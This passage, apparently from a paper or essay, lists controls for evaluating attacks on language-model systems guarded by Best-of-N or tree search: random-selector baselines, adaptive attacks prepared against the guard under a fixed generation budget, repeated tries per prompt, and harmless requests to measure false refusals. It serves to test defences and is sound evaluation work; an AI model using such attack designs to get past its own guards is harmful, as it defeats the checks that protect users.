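4. **The same prompts with a random choice in place of $r$.** In Best-of-N this is equivalent to running $M$ alone. In a tree search it shows what revising answers does by itself.
5. **The attack prepared afresh against the guarded system.** The company should fix the total number of answers the attack may generate, so that a larger $N$ doesn't also mean a larger attack budget.
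6. **Many tries per prompt, with results for each request.** An average can't show whether persistence would pay off.
7. **Harmless requests on the guarded system.** This gives the rate of false refusals.

Which of these is necessary depends on the claim. Anyone who says that an attack defeats the search has to run the attack's prompts on $M$ alone. Anyone who says that more candidates make a system less safe has to keep the prompts fixed while changing $N$. A company that says its guard is safe has to let someone design an attack against that guard, with a budget at least as large as a determined customer could have.
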